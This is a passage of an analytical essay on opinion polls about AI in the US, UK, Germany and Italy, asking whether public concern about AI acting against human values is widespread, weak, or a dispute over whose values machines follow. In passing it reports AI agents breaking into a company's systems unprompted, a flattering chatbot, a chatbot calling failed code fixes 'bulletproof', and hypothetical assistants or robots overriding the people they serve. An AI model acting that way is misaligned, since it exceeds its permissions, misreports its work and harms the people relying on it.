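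Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended a good deal on the wording. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle option, and only 9% gave a positive answer in each. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% said good and 57% said bad.

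All five surveys used probability samples. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers, and the other pollsters used panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out opt-in panels, which people choose to join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its own panel. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the CBS News result deserves more caution than the others.

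Roser's comparison makes it very unlikely that loaded wording created the negative majority. But none of the five questions mentions how a machine treats human values. Someone who dislikes AI because it may take her job, or because a nearby data centre is noisy, will answer all of them negatively. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ipsos found that people were evenly divided on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, but most thought it bad for society. Much of the unease evidently concerns what AI will do to the country rather than bad experiences with a particular machine.

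### Mismatch, misuse and unease

A survey question measures concern about value mismatch only if respondents have the machine's own behaviour in mind. Many questions are about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked whether foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States in the next 20 years. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely and 43% very likely. *ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek news site Liberal.gr, reports that about 77% of 4,446 Americans surveyed by Reuters and Ipsos in August 2025 feared that people would use AI to cause political chaos, for instance by spreading fake videos. People could have both fears even if they were certain that machines always did as they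 were told.

University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers came closer to asking about mismatch when they surveyed Americans on the use of AI in science and technology. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that it would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful", and 59.4% that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Both statements describe in everyday words what alignment researchers want to prevent, but they also cover other problems, such as a laboratory explosion or scientists crossing the boundaries themselves. The agree-or-disagree format also encourages agreement. Since 51.7% agreed that there would be *valuable* unintended outcomes, at least 21% agreed that there would be both harmful and valuable ones. Those respondents may have been sincere, because a technology can have both.

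The table below sorts the main questions by what a worried answer most plausibly means.

| Subject of the question | Pollster | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models acting on their own to harm people | CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Most worry | Mismatch |
| Keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% call it extremely or very important | Mismatch, but as a priority |
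| Harmful unintended outcomes of AI in science and technology | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | 69.5% agree | Mismatch or ordinary accidents |
| People using AI models to harm others | CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | More worry than about AI acting on its own | Misuse |
| Foreign governments attacking the United States with AI | Gallup, 2025 | Nearly 90% think it likely | Misuse |
| Future AI threatening human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% concerned | Mismatch or misuse |
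| AI hacking secure computer systems | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 73% see a high risk | Mismatch or misuse |
| AI companies doing too little to prevent serious harm | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 73% worry | General unease |
| Increased use of AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% more concerned than excited | General unease |

The 73% figure on human survival could reflect either kind of fear. A respondent may picture an AI system that decides to get rid of people, or a terrorist who uses one to design a virus. The question about hacking is ambiguous in the same way, although some respondents must have thought of the agents in the summer's news that broke into a company without anyone telling them to.

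Nearly all of these phrases also come from pollsters, and respondents may not use them unprompted. The most common worry in the open-ended replies to Civiqs was false or inaccurate output. Pew Research Center put only 8% of the first associations with AI that people gave in February 2026 under robots and science fiction, so most people apparently don't think of AI in those terms until something reminds them to.

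### The choice between people and machines

When Quinnipiac's September poll asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said without prompting that neither would happen. The 19-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, since even a poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error under 6 points on that difference.

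Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was also concerned about human survival, they would make up only 33 of the 73 percentage points. That would leave 40% of all adults, more than half of those concerned about survival, who either worry more about what other people will do with AI or didn't pick a side. The proportion is higher still if some of those who chose the agents were unconcerned about survival. Anyone who cites the 73% as the share of Americans who mainly fear that machines will turn against human values is therefore exaggerating by a factor of at least two.

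The result is stronger evidence because Quinnipiac published its poll after weeks of news about rogue agents. People had more reason than before to see autonomous AI as the greater danger, but most still chose humans.

However, the question asked which danger was worse, and even people who were very afraid of both had to choose one, so the result doesn't show how many Americans worry about autonomous agents. The CBS News poll let respondents say they worried about both dangers, and most did. Together, the polls show that most Americans worry that AI will do harm on its own, and about a third consider that the greater danger.

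The two answers also don't match the definition of value mismatch. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot to write a letter that will frighten Elena into emptying her savings account, and the chatbot writes it. A respondent would call this humans using AI to do harm, but it is also a mismatch, because a system that took Elena's values into account would have refused. Some of the 52% may think a good machine should refuse. Others may see the chatbot as a tool, like a pen, and blame only the swindler. Nobody has asked them, so their answer doesn't show whether they are concerned about mismatch.

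The two answers also fail to cover the family's indiscreet robot. Nobody used the robot to hurt the family, and its remark was far too minor to count as harm to humanity. A person who cared only about small, domestic mismatches like this one would have had no suitable answer. National polls about rogue agents and extinction may therefore miss the kind of mismatch people are most likely to meet.

### Judgement and control in everyday decisions

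The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British institutes that study data and AI, asked 3,513 UK residents about particular uses of AI between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They drew respondents from a randomly selected panel, and 62% of the people they invited took part. *How do people feel about AI?* reports the share who were fairly or very concerned about each use: 75% for driverless cars, 63% for mental health chatbots, 59% for systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits, 58% for robotic care assistants, 47% for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 39% for facial recognition in policing.

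Respondents could then tick specific concerns on a list. For systems that assess benefit claims, 60% were concerned that people would rely too heavily on the technology instead of professional judgement, and 60% about whether the system would account for individual differences. For systems that predict loan repayment, the figures were 57% and 59%. If a man misses two payments while his wife is in hospital and the system rates him a bad risk, it has applied its rules correctly but overlooked something that most people would think relevant. A majority of the British public recognised this general problem, which is a value mismatch, when they saw it on a list.

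Other popular answers have less to do with mismatch. The main concern about robotic care assistants, selected by 82%, was that people would miss out on human contact. Even a robot with excellent values would have this effect if it replaced a human carer. The concern that the robot would be unsafe, selected by 59%, is more relevant, and it was also the biggest fear in the Italian focus groups.

The survey also shows that people can be concerned about a use of AI they had never heard of. Only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess benefit claims, but 59% were concerned about it, so at least 41% of the public must have become concerned, or said they were, after learning of it from the questionnaire. For robotic care assistants the figure is at least 34%, since 24% had heard of them and 58% were concerned. Facial recognition in policing worried people least, though 90% had heard of it. These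 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people must already know about a use of AI to be concerned about it. Some respondents will have answered without having a real opinion, but benefits and mortgages are familiar, and people may have applied what they already believed about officials and banks.

Many people want humans to make the final decision. In the British survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. When asked to weigh accuracy against explanations, 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important. The public seems to value something like VALAWAI's value-based explainability.

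Americans are similarly reluctant. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% thought that AI should play no part. These answers don't necessarily show that people distrust the machine's values, since someone might believe that a prisoner deserves to have a human decide on his release, however wise the machine is.

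"Loss of control" can therefore mean that a machine escapes from the people in charge of it, as in films, or that people gradually hand their judgement over to it. More people seem to worry about the gradual kind than about the extreme form of the first, human extinction. In the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In Britain, the most common concern about general-purpose chatbots, chosen by 66%, was that they would weaken people's problem-solving and critical thinking. Such dependence can also involve a mismatch between a machine's behaviour and people's values, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

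These everyday worries are probably the best support for the view. They are widespread, and people can have them without believing that a machine will rebel. However, they mix concern about how the machine will behave with concern about how people may harm themselves by relying on it.

### Evidence from other countries

The case for widespread concern rests mainly on American polls, and Americans may be unusually worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's research. The claim that people are concerned about AI may therefore be true of the United States and Britain but have much less support elsewhere.

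Pew's question measures general unease, so lower figures abroad don't show whether people there worry less about value mismatch. They could be relaxed about jobs and still dread machines that act on their own. To find out, pollsters would need to ask probability samples in several countries something like Quinnipiac's question about choosing between humans and autonomous agents, or the British questions about particular uses.

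The shortage of such surveys also makes it harder to compare the two views so far. The Italian volunteers of 2023 and the American adults of 2026 answered different kinds of questions more than three years apart. Asking a random sample of Italians the American questions would remove at least one of these differences.

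## The view that the concern is widespread but weak

Most Americans tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, but it is less clear how much the worry matters to them. Elena said she was very concerned that AI might act against people's values, yet she votes on rent, hospitals and pensions. Sceptics of the polls think most worried people resemble her. Some also suspect that many respondents had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. The two claims are separate, since a person can sincerely hold an opinion and still give it little weight.

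### Opinions that exist only in the interview

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to *Philip Converse*, an article about his work, their answers on some issues changed so much between interviews that they might almost have been choosing at random. Converse reasoned that people with unusual but genuine beliefs would have kept them from one interview to the next. In a 1970 essay, he called the unstable views non-attitudes.

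In the simplest version of the theory, a share s of the public has a real, fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question, and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. Everyone with a real opinion gives the same answer in two interviews, and so do half of the others, by luck. The share of people who repeat their answer is s + (1 − s)/2. If 60% repeat their answer, s is 0.2, so a fifth of the public has a real opinion.

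A steady national result is weak evidence of real opinions. If someone tosses a thousand coins repeatedly, about half will come up heads each time, even though many individual coins change sides. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023, but that alone can't show whether the same people are concerned each year. To find out, pollsters would need to ask the same people twice and publish how many changed their answers.

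Random answers can't explain all of the concern, however. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the threat to human survival, only 11% chose "not concerned at all", one of four possible answers. If people without an opinion split evenly among the four, they make up at most 44% of the sample and account for at most 22 of the 73 percentage points of reported concern. At least 51% of the sample would then be genuinely concerned. But people without an opinion may well not split evenly, because the question mentions a frightening possibility and "somewhat concerned" is an easy, polite and prudent answer.

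John Zaller, another political scientist, later offered a less harsh account. According to adambrown.info's summary, his theory is that people hold many competing considerations and answer with a weighted average of the ones that come to mind. A question about extinction might remind Elena of a film about killer robots, while one about daily life might remind her of the voice assistant that plays her music. She could sound worried in the first answer and cheerful in the second without inventing either.

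### What people mean by "concerned"

Survey questions about extinction are also ambiguous. In a YouGov poll in spring 2023, 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that respondents could have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these.

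Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings in its own April 2023 poll by asking 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. These effects could include anything from unemployment to extinction, so the share who worried daily about extinction was presumably smaller still. But Rethink Priorities didn't ask how much people worried about other subjects, and most respondents might have given similar answers about earthquakes or war.

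How likely people thought extinction caused by AI was also depended heavily on the question. When YouGov set no time limit, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Some people who call extinction by AI likely may therefore be thinking of the remote future, or may expect something else to cause extinction first.

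The polls differed most strikingly on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good and 31% more harm. In a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier, only 9% expected more good and 41% more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel, which may have made its results more positive. Differences in wording and recruitment can therefore produce both positive and negative results from much the same public.

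All these figures date from early 2023, before most of the rise in unease that Pew recorded that year. They are better evidence of how much a question's wording affects the answers than of how much Americans worry today.

### Expecting extinction and ranking AI low

More recent evidence of weak concern comes from a poll by The Argument, an American online magazine. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, it asked 3,008 registered voters about AI and the issues most important to them. According to Jain, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues.

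From these figures it is possible to work out how many of the people who expect extinction also rank AI highly:

- 27 − 25 = 2, so about 2% of all voters did both.
- 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.07, so about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two.
- 6 − 2 = 4 and 100 − 27 = 73, so among everyone else the share was 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%.

Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were thus hardly more likely to make it a priority than voters who didn't. Rounding makes this comparison imprecise. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and if the quarter is also rounded, between 1% and 3% of voters both held this view and made AI a priority. The share of worried voters who ranked AI highly could then be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten of them ranked two other issues above it.

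About 60 people in the sample, or 2%, both ranked AI highly and thought extinction likely. They seem to be a minority of the 6% who ranked AI highly, since about two-thirds of that group didn't think extinction likely. Those voters presumably had other reasons to care about AI, such as their jobs.

Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. The question let people choose only two issues, so a voter who would have ranked AI third counted the same as one who had never thought about it. Puck (2026), an American news outlet, published a similar poll from July in which voters chose the two most important issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI got 4%, far behind the cost of living at 45%. But education got only 2%, and few people would conclude that Americans don't care about their schools.

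### Issue rankings before the 2026 elections

Other pollsters let people rate each issue separately, and AI scored much higher. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections of 3 November. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, almost level with gun policy and abortion. Education, which had scored so low in July, was very important to 62%.

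Three other October results are similar. Between 8 and 12 October, the Associated Press-NORC Center asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that around four in ten voters in an AP-NORC poll wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. Gallup polled 1,057 registered voters by telephone between 1 and 19 October. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came top, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Climate change ranked lowest of the 11 issues, at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The construction of data centres, which house the computers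 behind AI, was one point higher.

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents judged | AI | Top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | The two most important issues facing the country | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Whether each issue was very important to their vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October | Which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
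| AP-NORC in National Herald, October | What should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living, about 80% |
| Gallup in EconoTimes and UA.News, October | Whether each issue was extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centres) | Economy and healthcare, 50% each |

Most of the difference between 4% and 44% probably comes from the question format. Voters can call every issue very important, but if they have to choose two, they must leave out the rest. Choosing two is closer to a real election, in which people have one vote for each office and must put up with a candidate's views on everything else. AI was far behind the economy in both formats.

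Like the answers to questions about general unease, these ratings partly reflect worries about jobs and data centres, so the share of voters who give much weight to machines' values is probably well below 44%.

### The harms people can see

Closed lists of issues remind people that AI exists, while open-ended questions do not. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked 1,146 adults to list, in their own words, up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. The ten most common answers in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) included immigration, healthcare, housing costs and taxes, but not AI. The question was fairly generous, since people could name four other problems and still mention AI. However, the answers came before the alarming news of summer 2026, and some people who mentioned jobs may have been thinking of AI.

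People show stronger feelings about the parts of AI they can see. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres in their area, including 43% who disliked them a lot, and only 8% liked them. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Tim Malloy, an analyst at Quinnipiac, said people were worried about noise and energy use. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effects on the environment over the previous year.

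The Argument found a similar pattern with jobs. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain says are already the most exposed to AI. Value mismatch is harder to mobilize people against, because there is no building to protest outside and the people affected often don't notice it, as when a chatbot flatters them.

### How often people think about AI

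Another way to tell a settled concern from a passing one is to ask people how often they think about the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, did this in a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that half of them had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with some frequency. A majority were concerned about those effects, so some concerned respondents must have seldom thought about them.

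The survey also tested what people knew about 16 things that AI can or can't do. The 15% of adults who did worst were less likely than others to have thought about AI's long-term effects, yet 70% of them said they were concerned. At least some of them seem to be showing the behaviour Converse described. But the 24% who did best thought about the subject more often, and half of them were very concerned, so non-attitudes are a poor explanation for their worry.

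An odd result elsewhere in the survey suggests that some respondents had trouble with the questions. 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% said it was a bad reason. Some of the 23% presumably thought that extinction wouldn't happen. Others may have missed the "not" and meant that extinction would be bad, in which case the pollsters recorded their fear as a lack of concern.

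The sponsor's aims are a reason to be cautious about some of the other results. For example, half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", but that condition makes it easy to agree. The question about how often people think about AI is less loaded, though some people may have exaggerated how often they do.

### Why a low ranking need not mean indifference

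One reply to the sceptics is that the concern persists when questions are worded differently. All five surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive answers. Views on policy were fairly stable in 2023, when YouGov tried three versions of a question about pausing some AI research and found between 58% and 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities described the arguments more neutrally and still found 51% in favour and 25% against. People with no opinion should have been easier to sway. Other answers, such as those to the good-or-harm question, are much less stable, so the reply is more convincing about support for caution than about predictions of what AI will do.

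Rethink Priorities also found a hint that people may understate their fears. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share of respondents who called it that themselves. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit what they believed, but people may also overestimate how worried others are.

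A low ranking is also normal for dangers that people haven't yet felt. Nuclear war was by far the most common answer to the question about the most likely cause of extinction, but Puck's list of 16 issues didn't include it. People can be very afraid of nuclear war and still vote on the price of food, because they face that price every week. Jain argues similarly that the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives.

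This reply is less convincing for the 27% who called extinction likely. If they expected it soon, it would be strange to rank anything above it. Their concern is weaker than it sounds if they meant the distant future or used "likely" loosely, as they may have. But they may also rank it low because they think they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

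Voting may seem especially pointless if neither party offers what people want. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on policies to deal with AI. WSHU reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI. People can say this in a survey without having to act on it, but the result suggests that some voters would give AI more weight if candidates clearly disagreed about it.

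### How quickly an issue can become important

A weak concern could become strong after a crisis. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of American voters said gun policy was extremely important to their vote, tying it with the economy as the top issue. Four months later the figure had fallen by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, so some voters may have felt the government had dealt with the problem.

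Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, but how much this would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the Court did so. In both cases, people already had views, and an event made those views matter more. If AI follows the same course, the concern that pollsters find today would predict fairly well which side people will take after a disaster, but would be a poor guide to how they will vote.

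The summer of 2026 was only a mild test of this view, because few voters felt any effect when OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems. In October, AI still ranked well below the economy. It may have become more important to voters over the summer, but the polls from before and after the break-in asked different questions, so they can't be compared directly.

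## The view that the real dispute is over whose values machines follow

The family with the indiscreet robot agreed that the neighbour should not hear about the daughter's visit to the clinic. But suppose the daughter is 17 and wants to keep the visit from her parents too. When her father asks the robot where she is, it will act against a family member's values whether it tells him or keeps quiet. Teaching the robot more about what the family considers private won't help, because the father and daughter disagree about that.

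Supporters of the fourth view think much of the public argument about AI is over whose values machines should follow. They say that people notice easily enough when a system they use goes against their values, and that the disagreement begins when someone has to choose those values. Some people would prefer a machine to have no values. The evidence that people notice a mismatch comes mostly from studies of users, and the evidence about which values they want mostly from surveys.

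### What users notice

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to keep a two-week "misalignment diary" about using language models as research assistants. Participants recorded any moment when a response didn't fit the situation or felt wrong, what they had asked for, how they reacted and how it ended. They then met in four small groups, for about three hours each, to work out why those moments had mattered.

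Many of the entries described plain errors, such as invented authors, false quotations and dead links. Others were closer to value mismatch. One participant asked broadly for publications on anti-slavery movements and received mostly American material. Another asked for advice on a study that might distress the people taking part, and the model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's approach. The advice was fluent and relevant, but a careful researcher would think it wrong. A third participant complained that ChatGPT described its corrections to some code as bulletproof when they didn't work. A few participants had no complaints.

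Arzberger and colleagues had asked the participants to look, so the diaries show what people can recognise when they are looking for it, but not how much they notice in ordinary use. The participants also came from the researchers' own academic networks, and academics may be unusually quick to spot a false quotation or a one-sided reading list.

The groups named research integrity and reliability as values at stake, along with more personal ones such as sustainability and care for other people. Most groups reached a shared understanding, though one saw a conflict between reliability and sustainability. This is less disagreement than the fourth view suggests, but the researchers had grouped people from similar disciplines, and a group with a historian, an engineer and a patient might have disagreed more.

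A larger project gives firmer evidence that people can tell a well-aligned system from a badly aligned one. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures how far users think a system shares their values. They illustrate the problem with a digital assistant that answers a lecturer's email while she is away. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The assistant has the lecturer's rules and past decisions, but not the values behind them. Because she has refused such requests before, it politely refuses this one, although she would have granted it.

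The researchers began with 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires, removed repetitive and irrelevant ones, and had seven experts judge the 274 that were left. About 600 people in the United States and Britain then each saw one of six scenarios and rated their agreement with the best 106 statements. The answers fell into two groups, and after a check on a separate sample of 259 people, 13 statements remained:

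- Value understanding, with eight statements, concerns whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. One of them is that the system "can put itself in my shoes".
- Value manifestation, with five statements, concerns whether the system's actions and results fit what the user wanted. All five describe failures, such as the system leading the user away from what they wanted, so agreement lowers the score.

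The two can come apart. The lecturer's assistant might seem to understand her perfectly until she reads the email it sent.

To see whether the scores respond to real differences, Hegemann and colleagues showed people either a self-driving car that turned left riskily across traffic or one that waited. Other participants saw a travel assistant plan a budget trip to London, England, or mistakenly plan an expensive one to London, Ontario. After adding more participants, the researchers had 658 people for these comparisons. Scores for value manifestation differed greatly between the good and bad versions. For the cars, the difference (Cohen's *d*) was 0.81 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random viewer of the careful car gives a higher score than a random viewer of the risky one is:

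Φ(0.81/√2) ≈ 0.72

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. About 28% of such pairs would therefore show the opposite result, and some of those people may prefer a brisk driver.

These comparisons are better evidence that people notice bad results than that they notice values. An assistant that confuses two cities called London has made a factual mistake, though one that ignores the traveller's budget comes closer to a mismatch in values. Scores on both parts of the questionnaire also correlated with general trust in the system, at about 0.6, so the questionnaire may partly measure overall approval.

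The questionnaire also measures how well a machine fits one person's values, and a machine can do that by violating someone else's. In one of the six scenarios, a care robot enforced its buyer's health goals against the patient's will. The buyer might rate that robot highly, while the patient might give it the lowest possible score.

### Four aims for AI in Germany and the United States

The best survey evidence on what people want from AI comes from *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,756 Americans between 1 and 6 March 2024 and 1,800 Germans between 14 and 18 March. Both samples came from opt-in online panels with quotas for age and gender, plus party in the United States and region in Germany. Respondents rated how important four aims were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very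 important).

| Aim | What the service does | US average (standard deviation) | German average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives accurate and reliable information | 6.02 (1.28) | 5.14 (1.66) |
| Safety | Avoids producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 (1.68) | 5.29 (1.75) |
| Fairness | Finds and reduces bias between groups of people | 5.54 (1.61) | 4.75 (1.71) |
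| Desirable social values | Encourages positive values and portrays an ideal society | 4.55 (1.78) | 4.43 (1.69) |

Accuracy came first in the United States and safety in Germany. Promoting desirable social values came last in both countries, although its average ratings were still above 4, the middle of the scale. Few aims for AI seem unpopular when a survey describes them in general terms.

Americans rated the first three aims higher than Germans did. After adjusting for age, gender, education, politics, support for free speech and AI use, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch put the gap at 0.82 points for accuracy, 0.65 for fairness and 0.26 for safety. For desirable social values, it was too small to distinguish from zero. They attribute the gaps to Americans' greater involvement with AI. In their survey, 27% of Germans never used AI at work or at home, compared with 11% of Americans. But a comparison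 of only two countries cannot separate the effect of AI use from other differences between them, including how readily people give high marks in surveys.

Differences within Germany offer some support for the explanation. Among Germans, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI use went with an extra 0.26 points for fairness, so those who used AI very often would rate fairness about 1.6 points higher than similar Germans who never used it. Among Americans the corresponding difference was only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Americans have heard so much about AI that even non-users have much the same expectations as users. It could also be that Germans who already expect AI to be fair are more willing to use it.

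Women rated all four aims higher than men did, especially safety (by 0.51 points) and fairness (by 0.34). Women face more online harassment and misrepresentation, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think this may explain their greater interest in protection. The gap was larger in the United States than in Germany. For safety it was 0.69 points versus 0.29, and for fairness the German gap was too small to rule out chance. Older people also gave slightly higher ratings to every aim.

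Supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and the Green Party in Germany rated each aim about 0.2 points higher than other people. Respondents further to the left gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and fairness, but the rating for fairness fell by only about 0.6 points from the far left to the far right of the seven-point political scale. If the dispute over AI's values simply followed party lines, these differences should have been much larger.

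In this survey, people who valued free speech highly gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and fairness than other people did. This is surprising because, in earlier research on social media, this group tended to oppose restrictions on what others could post. The researchers suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech that deserves protection. If so, people may not divide over AI the way they do over social media, even when the content is identical.

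### Why support falls as the aim becomes more political

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected less support for fairness and desirable social values than for accuracy and safety. Accuracy and safety rest on widely accepted norms, and a person can want both without having a view on how society should change. Pursuing fairness and desirable social values requires someone to decide what the machine should show instead of what its data would lead it to show.

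Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons are women, but only 10% of the surgeons in an image generator's training pictures are. If a user asks for 100 pictures of a surgeon, the generator might draw about 10 women without any adjustment. Correcting the bias to match the real world would mean drawing about 30. Promoting an ideal in which men and women become surgeons equally often would mean drawing 50.

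Few people would object to the generator drawing the scalpel correctly, which is a matter of accuracy. Moving from 10 women to 30 requires people to agree that the pictures should match reality, and to agree on whose reality, since the user may live in a different country. Moving from 30 to 50 requires agreement on the ideal. Some people who want more women to become surgeons would still say that a picture generator should not be used to encourage it. Others would say that drawing only 30 helps keep things as they are. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore think the more political aims raise doubts about who has the right to decide.

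This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it directly. Respondents rated how important each aim was when they chose a service, but didn't say whether they objected to any. A person choosing a chatbot may rate accuracy highly because wrong answers waste her time, and rate social ideals lower because they do nothing for her, even if she has no objection to them. "An aspirational view of society" is also vague, and people may give middling ratings to things they don't quite understand.

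A low average also doesn't prove that people disagree. The standard deviations in the table measure how widely answers spread around the average. In Germany they were almost the same for all four aims, so Germans differed about as much over the importance of accuracy as over that of desirable social values. In the United States, answers on accuracy were closer together, partly because the average was near the top of the scale, which left less room for the answers to vary. American answers varied nearly as much on safety, a supposedly uncontroversial aim, as on social values.

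Jungherr and Rauchfleisch seem mistaken in concluding that ideology predicts support for promoting social values in the United States, and that the American debate on this is therefore more developed and polarised. Their separate results for each country show the reverse. In Germany, support fell by 0.13 points with each step to the right. In the United States, it rose by 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Democrats did rate the aim slightly higher than other Americans, so politics played some part, but these figures give no sign that ideology divided Americans more than Germans.

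The survey could nevertheless have missed a good deal of disagreement, because it didn't name any of the "positive societal values" that AI might encourage. A man who wants chatbots to speak well of marriage and religion and a woman who wants them to question both could each give the aim a 7. To find out whether people disagree about whose values AI should follow, a survey would have to name the values or describe cases in which they conflict. The question about the father and his 17-year-old daughter would probably divide people more than any of these four aims.

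There is some evidence that the public and the people who build AI disagree about which values matter most. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) cites a survey by Jakesch and colleagues that compared a representative sample of Americans with AI practitioners and crowdworkers. The practitioners considered responsible-AI values less important overall and put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public prioritised safety, privacy and performance. The public's priorities roughly match the order of the American ratings above. The survey also suggests that developers who rely on their own judgement may choose priorities that their users don't share, even if neither group is hostile to the other's values.

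### Whether a machine should have values at all

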